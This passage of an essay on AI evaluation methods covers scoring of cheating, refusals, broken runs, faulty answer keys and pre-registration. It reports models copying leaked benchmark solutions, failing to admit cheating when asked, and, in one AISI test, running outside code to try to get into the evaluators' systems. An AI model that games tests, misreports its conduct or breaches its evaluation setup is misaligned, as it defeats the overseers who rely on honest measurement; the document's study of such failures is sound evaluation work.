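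The match may be partly luck. The calculation includes any runs where Opus looked for the fix and still failed, and restricting internet access can block legitimate uses, such as reading documentation. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but it had the largest gap in the study, at 20.7 points. Still, the result shows that the failure rule can badly mismeasure skill, and only the repeat test revealed this.

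Cheating is sometimes visible in the score itself. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* says the company's Laguna M.1 model improved by 20 per cent over a weekend of training, reaching about 64 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped, so the team looked for a shortcut and quickly found one. A gain of 2 or 3 per cent might not have made anyone suspicious. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, attracted a lot of attention for beating much larger ones on the related benchmark SWE-bench before a developer noticed that it could read later versions of the code.

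Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to copying in some way. Poolside removed the leaked history, ran its tests on the repaired versions, and then had both a model judge and human reviewers check the runs. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar repairs but warns that more powerful models may find other ways around them. Evaluators therefore still need a scoring rule for cheating, even after closing every known loophole.

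### Missing problems and broken runs

Results lost to technical faults may also differ from the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions didn't reliably pass on its computers. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the remaining 477, so its score on all 500 would have been about 71 per cent if it had failed every missing problem and 76 per cent if it had solved them all.

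Excluding problems that even a known solution fails is much easier to defend than discarding runs in which an agent cheated, because those problems reveal nothing about the model. OpenAI published the names of all 23 excluded problems and had also used 477 problems for its earlier model o3, which scored 69.1 per cent. Comparisons with other companies are less reliable because the number of problems varies. Epoch AI leaves out 16, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. The fairest comparison would use only the problems that every evaluator managed to run.

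An evaluator can find broken problems before the test by running known solutions several times. Faults that appear during a run are harder to classify, because the agent may have caused them. For example, a time-out could come from an overloaded server or from the agent's own slow code.

nilenso's *Reference Tables* shows how much this can matter. In 730 runs per model on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended 12 without submitting anything and GPT-5 ended 107. With those runs counted as failures, Sonnet scored 43.7 per cent and GPT-5 scored 36.3. Without them, the scores would be 44.4 and 42.5, so a gap of 7 points would shrink to 2. Whether that is fair depends on why GPT-5 stopped.

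*Multi-step SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, scores a step as zero if the agent's code doesn't build, if fewer tests run than the benchmark expects, or if grading takes too long. Otherwise an agent could avoid a failing test by stopping it from running. But an honest agent may sometimes get a zero because of a fault it didn't cause. A protocol can limit this by allowing a repeat run when the log shows a cause outside the agent's control, such as a power cut.

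The evaluator has to apply that exception to successes as well as failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, and a harmless network warning appears in 10 of the successes and 10 of the failures. If the evaluator looks for faults only among the failures and repeats those 10 runs, about 5 will succeed and the score will rise to about 55 per cent. Repeating all 20 runs with the warning would leave the expected score at 50 per cent.

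### When the model refuses

Scoring can count refusals as ordinary failures. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. It mostly repeated that it couldn't comply, and often submitted this as its answer. The scoring program recorded a wrong answer each time, but AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the puzzles it hadn't tried.

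Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 35 of the other 70. For a customer choosing a product, the score is 35 per cent. A government may want to know what the model could do if someone got round its refusals, and that figure could be anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent. Discarding the refusals gives 50 per cent, but this would be too high if the model refuses the most dangerous tasks and those are also the hardest, as may be the case.

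When a model refuses a task, the evaluator can still try to measure the missing result. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the finished one. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests running the model again on tasks it refused. New instructions may be enough to get an answer, but the report should then give both scores, because the public will use the version that refuses.

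It can be hard to tell a refusal from giving up. Some models in AISI's study worked on a puzzle for a while, declared it impossible and stopped using their tools. Dubois and colleagues sort runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, where the model never attempts the task. After checking their results, they widened "indirect refusal" to include models that abandon a task and claim it is unsolvable. This catches disguised refusals, but it may also catch ordinary failures, where a model made a real attempt and got stuck. An evaluator who plans to repeat refused runs should separate these failures from refusals, or weak models will get extra attempts.

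### Defining cheating before the test

Organisations define cheating differently. AISI counts any action that aims at a shortcut and is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, counts cases in which a model solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and how the test works. Failed attempts therefore count as cheating only under AISI's definition.

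This difference could change many scores. CAISI searched its old logs of a hacking benchmark and found that every model had sometimes tried to guess the answer without solving the puzzle, though none of the guesses worked. If guessing counts as cheating and any attempt to cheat is scored as a failure, a model that guesses once and then solves the puzzle properly gets no credit. On three benchmarks, each kind of successful cheating affected only 0.1 to 4.8 per cent of CAISI's logs, though these are minimum figures.

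A usable definition of cheating describes evidence that a reader can find in a log. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines each kind of shortcut in coding tasks and lists the visible actions that indicate it. "The agent copied a published solution" is much easier to check than "the agent violated the spirit of the task". A list can't include tricks that nobody has thought of, so the protocol also needs a general rule against cheating and a person to apply it.

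The agent should receive the same rules as the people checking its work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that some of CAISI's own instructions were wrong. One prompt told models to use only the information provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the target software's source code. Correcting the prompts reduced the reviewing tool's false reports of cheating. METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

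CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard cheating runs if they are rare, and count them as failures if they are common. When only one run in 100 is affected, the choice hardly matters. But cheating may be rare for one model and common for another, so the evaluator should choose one rule for both before the test. Suppose model X succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and never cheats, while model Y succeeds without cheating in 48 of 100 and cheats in another 10. If cheating counts as failure, X wins by 50 per cent to 48. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, Y has 48 successes in 90 runs and wins by 53 per cent to 50.

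### Who reads the transcripts

The tested model can't reliably apply the definition of cheating to its own behaviour, so someone else has to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI uses "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

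People at AISI review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes. AISI also uses a language model to monitor large numbers of runs, and tests this monitor on cases of cheating people have already found. It treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures. CAISI combines verdicts from several model reviewers. Giving them the intended solution helped them recognise unintended ones. CAISI found it useful to begin with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could dismiss false alarms but would never see cases the reviewers missed. People then confirmed every successful case CAISI reported.

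A program can find some copied solutions without reading the transcript. SWE-bench (2025) used a script that strips out comments and looks for submissions containing the reference solution word for word. This check is easy to run and repeatable, but it misses copied solutions that an agent has reworded, and it can flag an obvious one-line fix that the agent wrote without copying.

A monitor's mistakes can hurt honest models more than dishonest ones. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of successful cheating and wrongly flags 5 per cent of fair successes, and every flagged run counts as a failure. An honest model with 55 fair successes in 100 runs scores about 52. A model with 50 fair successes and 20 successes by cheating loses 2.5 fair successes, keeps 4 by cheating, and also scores about 52. If people check every flagged run, the honest model scores 55, but the other scores 54 instead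 of 50 because the 4 cases the monitor missed are never checked.

People therefore need to check a sample of the runs that the monitor cleared, as they would with any model grader and as Dubois and colleagues recommend. The sample should include runs from every model in the comparison, because an evaluator who investigates only surprisingly good scores will miss cheating by models they didn't already doubt.

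Some runs need more than one label, because they involve both a fault and cheating, and a single label would leave one of them out. In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way round it, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. That run should not count as a failure at hacking, because no model could have solved the task, but it is still strong evidence of how the model behaves when it gets stuck.

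## What should happen when the answer key is wrong?

A faulty set-up can make a task impossible, and a mistake in the answer key can get a correct answer marked wrong. Evaluators usually discover a mistake in the key when a good model misses an item and someone investigates. Correcting the key then raises the model's score. But evaluators have little reason to check items where the model's answer matched a wrong key, so mistakes in the model's favour stay in the score.

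### Rechecking only the misses

Suppose a model matches the key on 900 of 1,000 items. An evaluator rechecks the 100 misses, finds 30 where the model was right and the key was wrong, and raises the score to 930. If the key was also wrong on 10 of the 900 matches, the correct score is 920.

| | Key is right | Key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the key (900) | 890 | 10 |
| Model differs from the key (100) | 70 | 30 |

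The model's correct answers are the 890 and the 30. Rechecking the misses can only add points. The model may have matched the 10 wrong keys by luck, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote them, or because the test was in its training data.

In diagnostic medicine, this is called discrepant analysis. Researchers compared a new test for an infection with an older one and used a third test only on the samples where the first two disagreed. Mistakes that the new and old tests shared therefore went undetected. Statisticians objected in the 1990s that the method tends to make new tests look better than they are.

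Rechecking the misses still helped in the example, because 930 is closer to 920 than 900 is. But it can make a score less accurate. If the evaluator had found only 10 wrong keys among the misses, and the model had matched 15 other wrong keys, the score would have risen from 900 to 910 when the correct figure was 895.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on statistics exams, reviewed the answer key for a multiple-choice question only if at most one model had matched it. This review found two wrong keys in a high-school exam, but it could not have caught a wrong key that two or more models had matched.

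The bias is worse when an evaluator rechecks only one model's misses. Suppose a rival model also scored 900, and the evaluator applies the 30 corrected keys to both models. On those items, the rival might have given the right answer 15 times, matched the wrong key 10 times and given some other wrong answer 5 times. Its score becomes 905, so the model whose misses the evaluator rechecked now leads by 25 items instead of being tied.

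The evaluator can avoid this by rechecking every item that any of the compared models missed. The only wrong keys left are then the ones every model matched. Correcting those would lower all the scores equally, so the gaps between the models are already right, even though each score is still too high. The remaining errors matter later, when a better model answers one of those items correctly and loses a point for it.

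### Two audits of coding benchmarks

The answer key for a coding benchmark is usually a set of hidden tests that a solution has to pass. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. It stopped reporting scores on those 500 in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-verified any fault they reported.

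The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests enforced details that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three. The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

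The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and faulty tests are a common cause of such failures. The selection also limited the kinds of fault that the engineers could find. A test that accepts broken code makes a problem easier, so most problems with such tests would be among the 362.

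A model can also pass a faulty test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the benchmark in training. In its reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. Those passes are like the 10 matches to wrong keys in the example, and an audit of GPT-5.2's failures would have missed them.

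OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later, as Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249.

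OpenAI reports these totals as 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both percentages count none of them as broken.

OpenAI's 74 per cent figure describes how often the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories of fault that the agents had chosen. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports it as how often the two reviews agreed, but it doesn't show how often both gave the same verdict on whether a task was broken. Judging by the totals alone, they could have done so for anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent of the 286 tasks.

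Much of the gap between the two totals comes from tests that are too lenient. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents. Without those tasks, the two reviews found nearly the same share of broken ones, 24.7 and 23.3 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks are unsolvable. One person's audit isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI's filter didn't miss many unsolvable tasks.

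### FrontierMath and MMLU

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised corrected scores after a human review. The second version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 per cent of the original 350 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Because the review covered the whole benchmark, not just the problems that models got wrong, 42 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the original benchmark's error rate, though it could be too low if the reviewers missed some errors.

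MMLU is an older set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63, and one of the other two had no fully correct option.

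Experts had already corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, so Yue and Vance could check how many wrong keys this method misses. The 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of those, so the method missed 51, or 60 per cent. If the 63 wrong keys it found are 40 per cent of the total, there are about 158, or 2.9 per cent of the questions. The real number is probably higher, since models and experts both find obvious errors most easily.

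The experts' corrections came from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which had people re-annotate 5,700 questions across all 57 subjects and found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it analysed. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimated error rate of 6.49 per cent for MMLU as a whole. That figure includes faults such as missing context as well as wrong keys.

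| Audit | Items examined | How the auditors chose them | Faulty, of those examined | Faulty, of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | o3 often failed them | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | Automated filter | 69.9% | At least 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers | 286 of 731 | Automated filter | 87.1% | At least 34.1% |
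| FrontierMath | All 350 | No selection | 42% | 42% |
| MMLU, 12 models | 69 of 5,406 | All the models agreed against the key | At least 91.3% | At least 1.2% |

The minimum figures also assume that the auditors were right about every item they called faulty.

### How much does selection inflate the error rate?

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how the way images are selected affects the share of wrong labels in ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. In earlier work by other researchers, people had relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels in any selection. By the newer relabelling, 11.1 per cent of all the original labels were wrong. The share was 28 per cent among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, about a quarter of the set, and 61 per cent among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

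A strict selection gives auditors a list with more errors in it, but it also misses more errors elsewhere:

share of all errors found = error rate among selected items × share of items selected / overall error rate

Checking the images that all 66 classifiers missed finds about 21 per cent of the wrong labels (0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111). Checking the images that the single classifier missed finds about 63 per cent, but there are more than six times as many images to check.

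The same effect can damage a benchmark while developers are building it. To make a test hard, they often keep only the items that current models fail, including those with wrong keys. Guo found that 32 per cent of the images that one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, took from ImageNet had no correct label. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, found wrong or misleading answers to about 29 per cent of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard test. Hurried checking probably contributed, since experts spent only a few minutes on each question.

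### When models agree against the key

On MMLU, when the models unanimously disagreed with the answer key, the key was nearly always wrong and the models were right. But adopting the models' shared answer without consulting experts works much less well on harder questions.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tests 12 models on medical questions. On 94 of the questions that none of them got right, at least eight models gave the same answer. An audit confirmed faults in 59 of these questions (63 per cent), but the reviewer's answer matched the models' in only 45 (48 per cent). Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer, so the models' agreement didn't settle the correct answer.

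The tested models' errors overlap, as model graders' errors do. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models to check the keys of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 per cent when the study shuffled the answers between questions. On 134 questions, all the models with a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. The study publishes these questions as candidates for people to review, not as proven errors in the key.

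*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13.4 per cent of models' unanimous answers on one medical benchmark were wrong, as were 79 per cent on a much harder one. These rates assume the key is correct, so they include any correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the key. Changing the key to match the models' unanimous answers would avoid that problem but create a worse one, because the key would be partly based on the answers of the models it is used to score.

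### Reviewers and reference standards

Like a grader brought in to settle a disagreement between two others, someone who rechecks an answer key shouldn't know which items are in dispute or what the models answered. *From Small to Large* gave its auditor a mix of three groups of questions: 445 on which the leading models disagreed, 107 that every model missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model got right. The auditor couldn't see which group a question came from or what any model had answered, and it chose its own answer before rating the key.

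The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, so it may have shared the tested models' mistakes even without seeing their answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every question the auditor had flagged, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Among the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 of the auditor's 68 flags stood. This rule protects correct keys from mistaken changes, but it makes the final error count too low if the second reviewer defends some wrong ones.

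Diagnostic researchers handle the same problem with a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several imperfect sources into one answer. They apply it to every patient, or to a random sample, without using the new test's result. In discrepant analysis, by contrast, the new test helps determine which patients are checked again, so it influences the standard used to judge it.

The insurance company could check the answer key for its multiple-choice exam against the policy's wording, a claims handler's answer written without seeing the key, and the way the company settled a similar claim. It might change an answer in the key only if two of the three sources support the same alternative. Relying on a single expert is cheaper, but that person's mistakes could end up in the key.

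*SALUS* (2026) built a clean version of a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries. Two doctoral students independently reviewed every item. The researchers then compared the students' judgements with two published collections of errors and with complaints on the benchmark's website, and rechecked any item on which they differed. This method also rechecks only disputed items, but the disputes were between reviewers and earlier critics, so it didn't favour any model under test. The researchers found 166 errors, 134 of them incorrect queries.

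New evidence seems more useful than another round of argument. In *Unanimously Wrong*, retrieved documents that contradicted a unanimous answer overturned 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers but only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate overturned none of the 746 unanimous answers it was tried on.

Even careful relabelling may leave some labels in doubt. ImageNet's two relabellings agree for only 86 per cent of images on whether the original label is right, and they give overall error rates of 11.1 and 15.7 per cent. Evaluators should therefore state which reference labels they used for a corrected score.

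### Sampling the undisputed items

An evaluator who can't review everything can check all the disputed items and a random sample of the rest. In the example with 1,000 items, the evaluator might sample 200 of the 900 matches. If 2 of those have wrong keys, about 9 of the 900 probably do, and the best estimate of the score is 921. This estimate is fairly rough, because the true number of wrong keys among the matches could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32, which would put the score between 898 and 928.

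If 5 per cent of the undisputed keys are wrong, a random sample of 60 will miss all of them about one time in twenty. A sample of that size can rule out a very high error rate, but a company that needs to know whether a score is 92 or 93 per cent would have to check far more items.

*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, audited the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 of the 31 that all 21 models got right. This is better than checking only the failures, but the second group wasn't a random sample. The auditors took the first 20 by question number, which followed the alphabetical order of the laboratories that wrote the questions. They also left out the 340 or so questions between these two groups. *Jais 3* acknowledges a similar gap, since its audit of Arabic benchmarks can't detect faults in items that all the selected models answer correctly.

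### Correcting the key and rescoring

How to handle an error depends on its source. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model errors, where the model's answer is wrong, from grader errors, where the grader fails to recognise a correct answer, and benchmark errors, where the problem or its reference solution is defective.

If the grader or the key is at fault, the evaluator can regrade every system's stored answers with almost no extra work. If the question is at fault, the evaluator needs to rerun the models on the corrected version. Epoch AI had one case of each in January 2026, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It regraded old answers to the problem that its grader had mishandled. For the problem with a faulty statement, it reran only the models that had scored above 10 per cent.

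Re-running only the stronger models was a reasonable way to save money, because weaker models were unlikely to solve the corrected problem, but it meant that only the stronger models could gain. Each of the 48 private problems is worth about 2 percentage points, so a weaker model with four correct answers (8.3 per cent) missed a chance to reach 10.4 per cent. Rescoring every model avoids this, though it may be impossible if a supplier has withdrawn an old one.

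Removing faulty items is quicker than correcting them, but it has the same bias if the auditors looked only at misses. In the example, removing the 30 items with wrong keys leaves 900 matches out of 970, or 92.8 per cent, which is still too high. Removing items may also change the balance of subjects. If the faulty items were mostly in virology, virology makes up less of the remaining test.

Whatever the remedy, the protocol needs to keep old and new scores separate. Epoch AI gave its January corrections a new version number, recorded what had changed, and still offers the first version of FrontierMath alongside the second. This record is especially useful because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset. He points out that OpenAI published its findings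 about the two coding benchmarks without labels for the individual tasks, so nobody else can exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a score.

An evaluator can also leave a benchmark unchanged. *MisleadQA* (2026) had people audit 150 of its items after finalizing the released version. The audit confirmed one problem, a question that may have mixed up two people named Elliott, but the item was left unchanged. With so few errors, keeping every score comparable is probably worth more than correcting one item. The same choice would be hard to defend for a benchmark with errors in 42 per cent of its problems.

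### Is it worth losing the old scores?

Corrections often change scores without changing which model is best. When *From Small to Large* removed its 125 flagged questions, every model's accuracy rose by two or three points, and the order stayed the same except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead. Scores also rose on the second version of FrontierMath, and rankings were broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Guo found that correcting labels on part of ImageNet-Hard changed the best model's accuracy by 1 point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

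Correcting a benchmark occasionally changes the ranking of models substantially. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a revision. Large changes are most likely when models score close to the maximum. If 4 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong and two models score 95 and 96 per cent, their order may depend on which one gives more of the same wrong answers as the key.

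Replacing a benchmark altogether makes old scores even harder to compare. In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that the switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Someone comparing the index before and after the switch would see an 11-point gain for Codex, though the system hadn't changed.

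The easiest way to preserve comparisons is to score several older models with both versions of the answer key. If they all gain about 3 points from the correction, a newer model's 3-point gain might come from the key too. The evaluator also has to recheck any pass mark. If the insurance company chose 65 per cent because a model it already trusted had scored 65 on the faulty exam, and that model scores 69 with the corrected key, the pass mark should rise to 69.

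## Does writing the rules down in advance work?

If the insurance company raises its pass mark from 65 to 69 after the model has taken the exam, the model's supplier may suspect that the company wanted the model to fail. The corrected answer key is a good reason for the change, but the supplier can't check that it was the real reason. The supplier would have little basis for suspicion if the company had written beforehand that the pass mark would move with the trusted model's score. Researchers call this pre-registration, which means recording the protocol before the results exist, with a date that outsiders can verify. It makes it much harder to pick a rule that suits the results, but it does little to fix a rule that was bad from the start.

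### From first draft to final report

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, turn pre-registration into a procedure with six phases. They have small and medium-sized teams particularly in mind, since these may have no evaluation routine of their own. The insurance company could follow it like this:

| Phase | What the evaluator does | At the insurance company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the target and what counts as success | Asks whether one named model can answer customers' questions, with a pass mark of 65 per cent |
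| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses the methods and specifies the analysis | Chooses 100 questions, two graders, a rubric and a rule for disputed answers |
| 3. Project plan | Writes the plan, circulates it and registers it | Files the plan with a registry that dates it |
| 4. Data collection | Runs pilots, then the full test | Tries some spare questions, then runs all 100 |
| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, does the planned analysis and checks how robust it is | Applies the rule and calculates the margin of error |
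| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and completes the registration | Reports the verdict and explains every departure from the plan |

At the end of phase three, the evaluator registers the plan by sending everything written so far, except sensitive details such as team members' names, to a repository that records the date. The plan can be public or shared only with a review board or another trusted party. The evaluator adds the final report at the end of phase six so that readers can compare it with the plan.

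Evaluators can change the plan in between. They can revise the protocol in phase four if a pilot reveals a problem, and they can adjust the analysis in phase five after a first look at the data. The second permission is the risky one, because a first look at the data led the insurance company's project lead to check grader B's marking but not grader A's. As a safeguard, the final report has to explain each deviation, so a reader can give less weight to a rule that the company adopted after seeing the totals.

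PREP-Eval is much less specific about conflicting results. One of its worked examples compares two face-recognition systems to establish whether the new one is significantly better, significantly worse or no different. The plan lists five measures, including sensitivity and specificity, and applies them across race, gender and age. The new system could easily do better on sensitivity and worse on specificity. An evaluator could register this plan, follow it exactly and still have to decide afterwards which system was better.

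Carro and colleagues tell evaluators to prepare for inconclusive findings but don't cover in detail how to turn results into a decision about deployment. They explain that the right decision depends on context, since a 1 per cent error rate may be acceptable in an image classifier but catastrophic in a self-driving car. Evaluators therefore have to supply the decision rule themselves, because a plan without one leaves the most important choice open.

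NIST's draft AI 800-2 also puts objectives first, which is sensible. But a finished report can present its objectives first even if someone wrote them last, and an outsider can only tell when they were written from a dated record.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Most of the evidence that pre-registration reduces false results comes from other fields. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally agrees to publish before the results exist. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Some of that gap may have other causes, since researchers might choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, and journals have long preferred to publish successes.

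Language models make it easier to cheat by p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. A researcher who uses a language model to label data can reword the prompt, rerun it within minutes and report only the version that worked. Ordinary pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because the researcher could have tuned the prompt before registering.

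Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. The researcher registers the whole procedure, including which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released. This prevents anyone from tuning prompts on that model before registration, as long as nobody involved has early access to it.

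They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by a language model, which they took to be none. The other was how often the second of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be about half the time. They counted a result as false if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as machine-written or picked the second day at least 53 per cent of the time.

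The researchers used 11 configurations. Six differed mainly in the prompt: zero-shot (with no worked examples), counterfactual, instructional, directional, few-shot (with worked examples), and one that combined a framing with rules for filling gaps. Two changed how much randomness the model used. The other three presented the items in batches of ten, once with the ordinary settings and once with each change in randomness. They ran these configurations on 14 models released before they registered their plan on 25 March 2026 and on six released afterwards. Whenever a configuration produced a false result with one model, they checked whether it did so again with the next.

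| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results that had a later model to check | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Failed to carry over in the pre-registered run | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Share of all usable results that were false | about 12% | about 24% |

The last row, calculated from the published results, helps to interpret the others. In the food diaries, 27 per cent of the false results carried over, while 24 per cent of all results were false anyway. A configuration that had "worked" on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. This is what the protocol is supposed to achieve, but the threshold of 53 per cent was also very low. A model that tossed a coin for each of 100 diaries would reach it about 31 per cent of the time. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that statistical significance would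 require 59 per cent. Only two of the 44 false results reached that level, so the food diaries mostly show that lucky results seldom repeat.

The peer reviews are a better test because false results were less common in them. About 26 per cent of those false results carried over to the next model, more than twice the background rate of 12 per cent. Tuning apparently kept some of its advantage there, so the protocol weakens p-hacking without eliminating it.

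The pre-registered run is too small to add much. It tested seven configurations on Grok 4.20, which came out six days after registration. All seven had produced false results with GPT 5.4, the last model released before registration. Six of the seven failed to carry over. The researchers disclose that GPT 5.4 wasn't on the registered list of pilot models, a small deviation from the plan. Using the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat, would have given five failures out of five, so the deviation doesn't explain the result.

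Some further checks favour the protocol. When the researchers imitated a cheat by choosing the most promising configuration, at least 60 per cent of false results still failed to carry over. Within any single company's models, at least half failed to carry over, though those samples were small. When the researchers built a real effect into the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as the old one did. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

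Committing to one configuration helps because trying many configurations, like trying many benchmarks, raises the chance of a false result. If the pass mark is 59 per cent, a model that answers by coin toss has about a 4 per cent chance of passing in one configuration and a 39 per cent chance of passing in at least one of 11 independent configurations.

An evaluator who has to judge one particular model can wait for new questions instead of a new model. If the insurance company registers its prompt, rubric and decision rule in October and tests the model on questions that customers send in November, nobody can have tuned anything to those questions.

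### Two model graders and a 25 per cent trigger

A plan can also specify what happens when graders disagree. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three language models everyday descriptions of imaginary worlds and asked them to work out the laws. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's physics. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second. Each model made five attempts per world, and an attempt passed only if every required part passed.

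A Claude model and a GPT model graded each stage independently. Zhang had registered that if they disagreed on more than 25 per cent of the outputs for any world, a person would review every disagreement and that person's verdict would count. The models disagreed more than that in all three worlds.

| World | Disagreements reviewed | Claude matched the person | GPT matched the person |
|---|---|---|---|
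| Aristotle's physics | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Force produces speed | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

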